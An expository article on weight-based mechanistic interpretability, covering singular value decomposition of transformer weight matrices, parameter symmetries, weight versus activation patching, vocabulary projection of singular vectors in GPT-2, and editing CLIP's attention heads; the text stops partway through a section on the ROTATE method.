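# Finding Subnetworks in Neural Networks from Their Weights Alone

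## Weights, activations and subnetworks

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, and reading those of a good image classifier would not show anyone how it recognises a dog. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by finding out what their parts do. Most of its methods run the network on example inputs and study its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. A smaller family of methods uses linear algebra and graph theory to break up the weight matrices, in the hope of finding groups of parts that work together. Because the weights are the same for every input, while activations exist only for inputs that somebody chose to run, there is some reason to hope that findings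 from weights carry over better to new inputs, though whether they do is an empirical question.

A layer's activations depend on its input as well as its weights. The layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line, to each result. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and its weight matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Given the input (3, −2), the first neuron computes 2·3 + 1·(−2) = 4 and the second computes 1·3 + 2·(−2) = −1. ReLU turns these into 4 and 0, which are the layer's activations. With the same weights, the input (1, 1) would give activations of 3 and 3. If layers had no nonlinearity, any stack of them would be equivalent to a single matrix. ReLU lets a neuron contribute on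 some inputs and output zero on others, and the matrix alone does not determine which inputs the layer will receive.

### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most weight-based work on transformers uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream with a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector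 into a score for each possible next token.

Neurons and attention heads read from the stream and write to it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has a stream of 768 dimensions and 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. A neuron has one read direction and one write direction. It takes the dot product of the stream vector and its read direction, applies its nonlinearity, and adds its write direction, scaled by the result, to the stream.

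An attention head moves information from one token position to another. For the current token it scores every token up to and including that one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one (an operation called softmax), and brings over a mixture of information in those proportions. Textbooks describe a head with four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matter only in pairs:

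- The QK matrix, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, takes the stream vectors at two positions and gives the score xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ (up to a constant). It sets where the head attends.
- The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, takes the stream vector at the attended position and gives what the head adds at the current one. It sets what the head copies.

The QK and OV matrices are fixed once training ends, but the attention pattern, meaning the proportions in which a head draws on each token, changes with every input. If one records the pattern on some text and freezes it, the output of a model with attention heads but no neurons becomes a linear function of the tokens. This is why it makes sense to study the OV matrix separately from the QK matrix.

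In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices is 768 by 768, but the head's inner space has only 64 dimensions, so each matrix is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can distinguish, is therefore at most 64. This means that a head ignores at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions when it reads and leaves at least 704 unchanged when it writes. Two heads can easily use separate subspaces of the stream and never interact, or one head can write to exactly the subspace that a later one reads. The product of the earlier part's write matrix and the later part's read matrix describes the link between them, and composition scores reduce that product to a single number.

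This picture is slightly incomplete because a transformer rescales the stream vector before each read (layer normalisation). Researchers can fold the fixed part of this step into the neighbouring weights, but the scale factor varies with the input, so an account based only on weights leaves it out.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of very simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction of the input, multiplies what it finds there by a number called the singular value, and writes the result along one direction of the output. In symbols,

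A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the v's are read directions, the u's are write directions, all of length one, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions. Every matrix has such a decomposition. If no two singular values are equal, there is only one, apart from flipping the signs of a u and its v together.

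The matrix from the small layer above, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), triples (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The two directions are at right angles, so dividing each by √2 to give it length one produces the singular directions, with singular values 3 and 1. (The read and write directions coincide here because the matrix is symmetric, but they usually differ.) The larger piece is a matrix with 1.5 in every place, the smaller one has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and they add up to the original. The earlier input (3, −2) is half of (1, 1) plus two and a half times (1, −1). Tripling the (1, 1) part and leaving the other alone gives (1.5, 1.5) + (2.5, −2.5) = (4, −1), which matches the layer's earlier output before ReLU.

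SVD is attractive because its largest pieces give the best possible summary of the matrix. The squared entries of the example add up to 10, which is also 3² + 1², so the larger piece accounts for nine tenths of the total, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has about 590,000 entries, too many for a researcher to go through, but it splits into at most 64 pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A large singular value means that the matrix would strongly amplify a direction if the stream pointed that way, but measuring how often it does requires activations.

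SVD also cannot give every feature its own direction if a network has more features than dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction. SVD finds directions at right angles to each other, and a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 of these. Networks appear to use many more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In a flat plane, three arrows can sit 120 degrees apart, each overlapping somewhat with the others. In hundreds of dimensions, a huge number of arrows can fit with only slight overlap, which does little harm if few features are present at any one time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from across the field, gives superposition as a key reason why researchers no longer regard SVD of activations as state of the art. SVD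 of weights has the same problem. If a matrix handles two thousand overlapping features in a 768-dimensional space, its singular directions cannot match them one for one, and some must be blends of several features.

### What counts as a subnetwork

Superposition is also part of why researchers look for groups of components. Sharkey and colleagues review considerable evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and single attention heads have much the same problem. A subnetwork, or circuit, is a set of parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable piece of the network's computation. A standard example is the induction circuit, named after its induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the latest word is "Ada", these heads raise the probability of "Lovelace".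 They depend on other heads in earlier layers, which are also part of the circuit.

Researchers can easily pick out a group of parts in a network, but they then have to show that the grouping is meaningful. They usually test this by ablation, which means removing or freezing a part to see what the network can no longer do. To ablate a head, they replace its output with zeros or with its average over a sample of text. Using the average tends to disrupt the network less, because an output of exactly zero may never have occurred in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual replacement and not from the loss of the head.

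Ablation alone proves little, because nearly any damage makes a network worse at something. The second test is to do the same damage to random groups of the same size and compare. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) froze a group of thirty heads in GPT-2 small at their average outputs, and the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy repeated sequences. Five random groups of thirty, with the same number of heads in each layer, gave a median loss of 1.9%. Another of Wang's experiments shows why this control is needed. In GPT-Neo-125M, deleting a random two-dimensional slice of the residual stream destroyed 60 to 98% of the copying ability. Any slice a method selected would have looked crucial there, and Wang dropped the model from the comparison.

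An ablation that doesn't change a network's behavior is harder to interpret than one that does. If two heads do the same work, removing one may have no visible effect, even though that head was contributing. Redundancy can also affect the weights. Elhage and colleagues mention that a head may have a weight of zero for some job only because another head already does it.

### Where data can enter

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. Each of these is a point at which a method may or may not need data:

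1. **Finding** the candidate group, or more generally the parts worth looking at.
2. **Saying** what the group does.
3. **Checking** that it does it.

"Data" here covers any input that a researcher runs through the network, strings of random tokens included. (The weights themselves come from training on data, of course, so no analysis of a trained network is free of data in every sense.)

Most work described as data-free uses no data to find a subnetwork, but does use data to interpret or test it. For example, Wang found a group of thirty heads from the weights, by graph clustering on the connections between heads. Wang knew what to expect of the group because it contained five induction heads, which Wang had identified from their behaviour on inputs. The test used prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better the model predicted the copy than the original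 tokens. This doesn't count against the result, but it means that the 94.7% figure is about copying random tokens, even though such tokens weren't used to find the group.

A part of a network can sometimes be described from its weights as well. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) multiplied a model's weights by its embedding matrix, which turns a direction in the residual stream into a ranked list of vocabulary items. A list of related words suggests what a part does, but testing that hypothesis still requires running the model on inputs, unless someone can prove the property for every input at once. Such proofs are rare and tend to cover narrow properties.

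### Different weights, same function

Very different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function, and anyone who works from weights has to account for this.

If all of a ReLU neuron's input weights are multiplied by ten and its output weights are divided by ten, its activation becomes ten times as large, but the next layer receives the same input as before. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling to argue against the then-popular idea that networks do well on new data when training ends in a "flat" region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. They showed that rescaling can make a standard measure of sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the network's output on any input, so that measure cannot explain how well the network does on new data.

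The same rescaling causes trouble for SVD. If we scale up the upper neuron in the earlier small layer so that the rows become (20, 10) and (1, 2), and scale its outputs down to match, the network still computes the same function. But the singular values change from 3 and 1 to about 22.4 and 1.3, and the leading read direction moves from (1, 1) to nearly (2, 1), the direction of the enlarged row. Someone interpreting the leading direction would then describe the same function differently. This exact problem doesn't arise in GPT-2 because its neurons use a smoother nonlinearity, GELU, for which the rescaling does not cancel. Renumbering the neurons of a layer doesn't change what the network computes, whatever nonlinearity it uses, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues several more symmetries of this kind for other components.

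An attention head's weights can change in many more ways than a neuron's without affecting what it computes. In a 64-dimensional head, multiplying W_V by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix M, such as a rotation, and W_O by M⁻¹ changes nothing, since (W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V. The query and key matrices allow the same kind of change. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that for GPT-2-style attention, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve the function, apart from a negligible set of special cases. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation sits between the query and key matrices, so most choices of M no longer cancel. For a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the adjustable numbers on the QK side from 4,096 to 64 but doesn't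 affect the OV side. Neurons in Llama-style models can also still be rescaled, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains. These neurons multiply two readings of the stream together, so one can enlarge the reading that does not pass through the nonlinearity and shrink the output to match.

A sound weight-based measure should not be affected by any such changes. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that if a quantity changes when the function does not, it describes the particular weights and not what the network learned. By this standard, the size of a head's value matrix means nothing by itself, and neither do its largest entries. Dar and colleagues also split each head into 64 parts, one for each dimension of the inner space. The parts add up to the right matrix, but rotating the inner space produces a different set of 64.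 The SVD of the whole OV product meets the standard because the product does not change at all. Composition scores meet it too, but they do not reflect how strongly a head writes overall, which does affect the function.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) introduces a measure designed with these symmetries in mind. For models with rotary encoding, the measure divides the squared size of the change that rotation makes to a head's QK matrix by the squared size of the unrotated matrix, then averages this ratio over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 tokens and so on. The result, ρ, measures how much the head could use position. Bento proves that if ρ is exactly zero, the head's scores do not depend on any of the sampled distances, for any input. This is one of the few checks that need no data. The measure is not perfectly invariant, because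 adding a constant to all of a token's scores can change ρ without changing the attention pattern. Bento expects this effect to be small because training usually penalises large weights that do nothing.

In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low ρ tended to be induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. Bento had to run the models on repeated random sequences to identify the induction heads. In Mistral-7B, the largest of the four, the ten strongest induction heads all fall within the lowest 30% of ρ values, but that range includes about 300 of the model's 1,024 heads. Bento interprets ρ as a measure of capacity rather than use, so a head with high ρ may still ignore position on a given input, and a head with low ρ need not be an induction head.

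## The argument for looking at weights

Researchers who study weights often compare neural networks to software. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens a network's weights to a compiled program that somebody has to reverse-engineer. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post by an interpretability company, compares the study of activations to watching a program's variables as it runs without ever reading its source code. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, spell out what could go wrong with activations, in a post they wrote at Apollo Research. Put together, the argument goes like this:

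1. The weights contain the whole learned computation, while activations only show its results on a sample of inputs.
2. Structure that researchers find in activations may belong to the data and not to the model.
3. So researchers should look for the units of computation in the weights.

### What the weights determine

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives a practical reason to care about the first premise. Activation-based methods often fit simpler functions to each layer's inputs and outputs. Because these functions have a different form from the network's own, it is hard to use them to predict how the network will behave on other kinds of input.

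However, knowing what a network would do on every input is not enough to know which of its weights matter in practice. Take the small layer from earlier, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose that its two inputs are always equal in the training data. On any input (t, t), both outputs are 3t, as they would be if every weight were 1.5. The smaller of the original matrix's two SVD pieces therefore contributes nothing on this data, but nobody could tell that from the matrix alone. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) makes the general point that the freedom to change weights without changing behaviour depends partly on how many dimensions the activations span over the training data.

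A matrix also has more than one decomposition. The example matrix is the sum of its two SVD pieces, but it is also the sum of its two rows, each padded with zeros, and both versions consist of two rank-one matrices. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone do not specify which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses. A comment on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post makes a related point about safety, that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

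These objections show that weights alone leave much unknown about which parts of a network are in use, but data can also fail to reveal differences between layers. On the input (3, −2), the original layer computes 4 and −1 before ReLU, while the layer with 1.5 in every place computes 1.5 twice. Activations recorded only on inputs whose two entries are equal would never reveal this difference, but anyone can see it in the weights. This is a good reason for people who worry about unfamiliar inputs to look at weights.

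It is less clear that the difference is part of what the network *learned*. Plain gradient descent changes each row of the matrix only along the inputs the layer receives. If the two inputs were always equal, training would never have changed the layer's response to (1, −1), and the random initial weights would still determine it. The weights therefore contain everything the network learned, but possibly also things it didn't learn.

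### Structure that comes from the data

The most popular activation-based tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a large dictionary, and researchers then treat the directions as candidate features. Chughtai and Bushnaq worry that such methods will find "features of the activations", which describe the statistics of the activations, instead of "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. They give four main examples:

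- A model receives two numbers that always fall on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats the numbers as unrelated, but the curve still shows up in its activations, and a researcher could easily take it for something the model knows about.
- A model approximates a curve in a ten-dimensional space using 100 directions, with the finest resolution where later layers need it. A sparse autoencoder with 500 entries might cut the same curve into 500 short segments, because nothing in the activations indicates which stretches matter.
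- A model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will learn one for each combination, since this way only one entry is active at a time and not two.
- Ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The output weights read only one direction of the ten-dimensional activation space, and the rest is a by-product of the approximation. Decomposing the activations will probably not turn up the right direction, though it is sitting in the output weights.

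These are all thought experiments, but experiments on random networks suggest the worry is real. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders score about as well on interpretability for a transformer with random weights as for a trained one. A random transformer has learned nothing, so the structure behind its scores must come from the text or the architecture.

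*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also finds high scores on a random GPT-2, but there the features don't reappear when one retrains the autoencoder from a different random seed. Stability across seeds is therefore a useful check, though trained models don't always pass it comfortably. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model uses.

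Several commenters on the post suggested adding causal tests. If altering a supposed feature while the model is running doesn't change the output, the feature was probably a property of the data, not the model. For the x² example, one commenter worked out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is a multiple of the missing direction. Another thought that the red-square problem hardly matters, because the effects of red squares and red circles together account for everything that red does.

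Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that causal tests give some signal, but that a direction close to one the model uses could also pass them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also shows that overwriting part of the activations can change the model's behaviour exactly as intended and still give a misleading picture of how the model produces that behaviour. Causal tests also come after someone has chosen the candidates, so they can reject a bad feature but can't supply a better one.

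Chughtai and Bushnaq also replied that they were criticising methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation. This narrows their claim considerably, because it excludes methods that need gradients or later layers to find their features. They agreed that the post contains no conclusive argument. It gives good reasons to be suspicious of features from a single layer, and weaker ones to be suspicious of activation-based methods that take later computation into account, although Chughtai and Bushnaq doubted that any public method of the time could handle all their examples.

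### Looking for the parts in the weights

One remedy Chughtai and Bushnaq proposed was to use weights "instead of or to supplement activations". They thought one could, in principle, skip the step of finding features and divide the weights directly into circuits, by searching for the division that minimises some measure of complexity. Apollo Research was already trying this approach, known as parameter decomposition, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method for it. Chughtai and Bushnaq also acknowledged that most researchers study activations for a good reason, which is that activations have far fewer dimensions than weights. GPT-2 small, for example, has a 768-dimensional residual stream and about 124 million weights.

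A matrix is only part of a mechanism, though, because nonlinearities and attention patterns depend on the input. *Bilinear Decomposition* points out that no simple formula independent of the inputs describes how features interact in a ReLU layer. In attention, how much a head copies from one token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Even a large weight may link two parts that never interact on real text. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, call such a weight an interference weight.

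Advocates of looking at weights mostly accept this. Braun and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. For example, a weight has no effect if it reads a direction that is absent from the current activations. Their method has to run the model because it looks for pieces of the weights that can be removed on most inputs without changing the output. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, propose a lighter way to combine weights and activations, taking candidate features from the SVD of a head's QK matrix and then checking the activations for them.

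So the argument supports looking for the parts of a computation in the weights, but it doesn't support doing so without data. A programmer with the source code will usually still run the program to see which branches it takes.

### Patching weights and patching activations

If studying activations and studying weights can identify different parts as important, the difference should be visible in a real model. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly, using three Llama base models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each, which has the same architecture but different weights. It covers six formatting instructions, such as writing without commas or entirely in capital letters.

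They first needed a way to measure whether a model had registered an instruction. They ran the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at each layer. Adding the resulting direction to the base model's stream made it follow the instruction more often, and they kept the layer where this worked best. They then ran the base model on prompts that contained the instruction, and changed one attention head or neuron at a time in one of two ways:

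- **Weight patching** replaces the part's weights with the tuned model's weights.
- **Activation patching** keeps the base model's weights, but replaces the part's activation with the one from the tuned model on the same prompt.

In both cases, the score is the share of the gap between the two models that the change closes. The gap is the difference in how closely their residual streams match the instruction direction.

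On the capital-letters task, activation patching picked out mainly attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching mainly neurons in early layers. Sun and colleagues report limited overlap between the two methods' top-ranked parts. They interpret the early neurons as likely sources, whose weights contain what instruction tuning added, and the middle-layer heads as collecting the signal and sending it on.

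Tuning might change an early neuron but not a later head that passes on the neuron's output. Copying the head's weights from the tuned model into the base model then does nothing, because they are identical in both. Copying the head's activation carries over the neuron's new signal, so the head looks important. An activation-based ranking can therefore miss the place where training stored a behaviour, which is a reason to study weights.

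Ablation gave some support to this interpretation. Removing a few of activation patching's top-ranked heads badly damaged performance, but putting the tuned versions of those heads into the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons found by weight patching did better on both tests. However, the recovery test is not fully independent of weight patching, because it also transplants weights and so favours parts chosen that way.

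Sun and colleagues also traced the top 20 heads from activation patching back to the neurons that supply them. On average, 34 to 37% of these neurons matched those from weight patching, depending on the model. Some agreement was again likely from the start, because the tracing score uses the same changes in weights and a gradient towards the same instruction direction.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the split between neurons and heads. In newer Llama models, several heads share their key and value weights, so the experimenters patched only each head's query and output weights. If tuning had stored something in the keys or values, a head's score would not show it. For neurons, they mostly used a gradient approximation, because patching every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days, compared with 28 seconds for the approximation. The approximate and exact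 lists of the top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% for the smallest model, but only 49% for the largest.

Despite its name, weight patching also runs the model on inputs to find the instruction direction, choose the layer and score every part. It needs a pair of models, so it can locate what instruction tuning changed, but it can't divide a single model into circuits. The neurons it finds also depend on the prompts. When Sun and colleagues transplanted the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction and tested the model on all six instructions, performance usually recovered most on the one they had used to find those neurons.

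## Reading GPT-2's singular vectors as lists of words

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied a much simpler method than weight patching to GPT-2. They split single weight matrices with SVD and turned each singular vector into a list of words. Their post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, reports that most of the lists have an obvious theme. Producing the lists doesn't require running any inputs through the model, but someone still has to judge whether the lists mean anything.

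### From a matrix to a list

Most of the post is about GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. For an attention head, the procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply W_O by W_V to get the head's OV matrix.
2. Compute its SVD, which has at most 64 pieces.
3. Multiply one of the singular vectors by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.
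4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

Researchers call the last two steps vocabulary projection. For a write direction, the list shows which tokens would become more likely if the head's output reached the end of the network unchanged. The same procedure works for the layers of neurons, known as MLPs. Millidge and Black projected the read directions of each MLP's input matrix and the write directions of its output matrix, because these directions lie in the residual stream.

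In head 10 of layer 22, one vector gives words about writing, two give words about recording, two more give newspapers and journals, and the seventh gives social media, especially Twitter. Head 8 in the same layer is mostly about countries and cities, but one of its vectors is clearly about computer operating systems. Head 3 has separate vectors for things like cold, rain and dogs, but no overall subject. Some of head 2's lists are punctuation patterns, and others make no sense.

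The list for a matrix's first singular vector usually contains just very common tokens. SVD does not determine the sign of each vector, so the bottom of a list is as valid to read as the top. The two ends often cover different aspects of one subject, and sometimes they are opposites, such as fire and ice.

### How many lists make sense

Millidge and Black estimate that 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors are highly interpretable in the later blocks (a block is one attention layer plus one MLP). To get firmer numbers, they labelled 40 vectors from each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLP input matrices by hand. They accepted a vector if about 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists that mixed several themes. Labelling all 960 vectors took about six hours. The share of accepted vectors rose almost steadily with depth, and most lists from the early layers were unreadable.

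They then automated the labelling with GPT-3 to cover the first 30 vectors of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. They first gave GPT-3 each list as a verbal aptitude test, in which it had to identify what most of the words had in common. They then used a second prompt to have GPT-3 check the answer, because it tended to produce themes for lists that had none. A vector counted as interpretable only if it passed both steps. The share of interpretable vectors rose from about 40 to 50% in early blocks to 80 to 90% in late ones.

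Millidge and Black found what they call a major inconsistency between their own labels and GPT-3's. By hand, they rejected most first singular vectors, accepted many of the next ones and accepted fewer further down, whereas GPT-3 accepted about the same share at every position. The prompt may partly explain the difference. One of its worked examples gives "prepositions" as the correct answer for a list of common tokens, including "the", "and", "a" and several punctuation marks, although the human labellers were rejecting lists of this kind.

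As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to matrices of random numbers and found no themes at all. This rules out the worry that the unembedding matrix turns any direction whatsoever into a sensible list. It doesn't show that singular vectors are better than other directions in the same matrix. A head can write to only 64 dimensions of the stream, and if that whole subspace has to do with publishing, a random mixture of its singular vectors might also produce a list about publishing. (Vectors with nearly equal singular values are hard to tell apart from their own mixtures in any case.)

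A better control would mix the top 50 vectors at random into 50 new directions, shuffle their word lists with the originals, and have a rater judge them all without knowing which are which. If the original lists were no more coherent than the new ones, the coherence would come from the subspace rather than the particular directions SVD picks. Millidge and Black tried vocabulary projection on single neurons and found most of the lists incoherent, but the comparison was informal.

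### Deleting a vector

A readable list is more convincing if removing its vector has the effect one would expect. Because SVD writes a matrix as a sum, the edit is a simple subtraction:

A_new = A − σuvᵀ

Millidge and Black gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the fire vector from head 3 of layer 22 lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting the head's other vectors did, and deleting the ice vector raised it. The comparison with other vectors from the same head makes this a reasonable test, though a single example can't show how often the labels predict the effect of an edit.

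Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, turn this kind of measurement into a general procedure for the MLPs of the GPT-2 family. They treat each piece of an MLP matrix's SVD as a detector (the read direction) paired with an effector (the write direction). They then use subspace contribution analysis to estimate how much each pair directly contributes to the model's predictions. Their method is orders of magnitude faster than the baselines, which are tools that researchers have to train, such as sparse autoencoders.

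The pairs come from the weights alone, but the second step needs data because a pair's contribution to a prediction depends on the input. Keeping both halves of each pair is better than reading one list, because the effector's word list doesn't show when the matrix will write it. Speed is a weaker argument for using these pairs, since any other fixed way of splitting the matrix would also be quick to compute.

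### When a list predicts the effect

Vocabulary projection assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. Dar and colleagues take this assumption furthest. Multiplying a stream vector by the embedding matrix and then by an inverse of that matrix gives back the same vector. This pair of multiplications can be inserted anywhere the stream meets a weight matrix, which turns an OV matrix into a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary item. Each entry gives the effect of attending to one item on the score of another. For QK matrices, each entry gives how strongly one item attends to another.

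In practice they used the transpose of the embedding matrix instead of an exact inverse, because people read only the top of each list, and with the exact inverse the top few items represent the vector badly. They also left out layer normalisation and the bias terms.

One of their tests does not depend on anyone interpreting the lists. They took a model fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used the two models' embedding matrices to translate what it had learned into a different model that had only been pretrained. In 30% of cases, this produced a classifier with 70% accuracy without further training, where guessing would give about 50%. So the vocabulary space preserves some of what the weights do, though most attempts were less accurate than this.

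In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured how well the assumption holds at different depths of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns and took the SVD of each block. They added the resulting write directions to the residual stream while the model processed short texts, and compared the change in each token's score with the change that vocabulary projection predicts.

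In the first six layers, the rank correlation for MLP directions was close to zero, between −0.03 and 0.07. It was between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24 (counting from 0), and reached 0.91 in the final layer. The high value in the final layer is largely expected, since only a normalisation step and the unembedding come after the final MLP. Attention directions had higher correlations in the first six layers, up to 0.53, and reached 0.75 in the final layer.

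This fits the pattern Millidge and Black saw, with readable lists mainly in later layers. It also suggests that an early vector may be meaningful even if its list is unreadable. Later layers may transform its output, in which case applying the unembedding matrix directly to the vector would not show what it means.

Manvi and Tajreen also report that directions from blocks capture far more of a layer's actual output than singular vectors of the whole matrix. In layer 12, the average attention direction from a block accounted for 20% of the output's squared length on Wikipedia text, against 9% for whole-matrix vectors. This comparison is misleading because the block directions overlap. The default settings give eight directions of each kind. The eight whole-matrix vectors are at right angles, so their shares can be added, and together they cover about 72% of the output. Eight block directions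 at 20% each would add up to 160%, so they must count some of the same output more than once. The experiment therefore gives little reason to abandon whole-matrix SVD.

### Reading the heads of an image model

The word lists come from a language model's own vocabulary, but the same idea applies to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) applies SVD to the OV matrices in CLIP's image encoder. Its method, SITH, covers the last four of the encoder's 24 layers. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head has 64 singular vectors. SITH describes a vector by projecting it into the shared space and comparing it with the embeddings of short phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts.

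Taking only the phrases closest to a vector gives a one-sided description. A vector for "a red apple" might be described by several kinds of apple, with no mention of red. SITH instead represents the vector as a weighted sum of phrases. It picks the closest phrase, works out which part of the vector is still unexplained, picks a phrase for that part, and repeats. It gives a bonus to phrases similar to those already chosen, which keeps the set coherent.

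One vector in layer 20 reads as the list "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". The list makes it clearer than any single phrase would that the vector is about there being two of something.

Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate how coherent each set was, and measured how closely the weighted sum matched the original vector. SITH balanced the two better than either taking the closest phrases or building the sum without the bonus. The coherence ratings are not very strong evidence, because the bonus favours coherent sets. The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions from phrases, after which the model lost almost no accuracy on several image-classification benchmarks.

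The researchers used images only to check the descriptions. For each vector, they retrieved the best-matching pictures from a collection of about 12 million, and a vision-language model judged whether the pictures fitted the phrases. The scores were consistently high. They also edited the model and tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset that puts birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat. They used a language model to find the vectors whose descriptions were about backgrounds, then set those vectors' singular values to zero. The main competitor was TextSpan, which labels whole heads from their activations on a large image dataset. "Worst group" in the table is the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

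| Edit to CLIP | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of singular values removed at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads removed according to TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors removed according to SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Millidge and Black's edits would need a control like the random row, on a larger scale. Comparison with that row shows that the labels identify vectors that matter for this task. SITH's advantage over TextSpan is small, but SITH selected its vectors without using any images.

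The other edits had much smaller effects. Strengthening the vectors relevant to a classification task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. Removing vectors about nudity and violence was meant to make the model return safe results even for unsafe queries. For unsafe captions, the share of searches with the right safe image in the top ten rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3%. A vector's description can be accurate even if the model also handles the concept elsewhere.

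### Searching for readable directions

SVD orders directions by how strongly a matrix amplifies them, regardless of whether people can read them. It also cannot divide a single neuron's write vector, which has only one singular direction. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, which searches for readable directions near a neuron's weight vector.

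The search relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by rare extreme values. For the token scores z of a direction, with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/s)⁴ − 3

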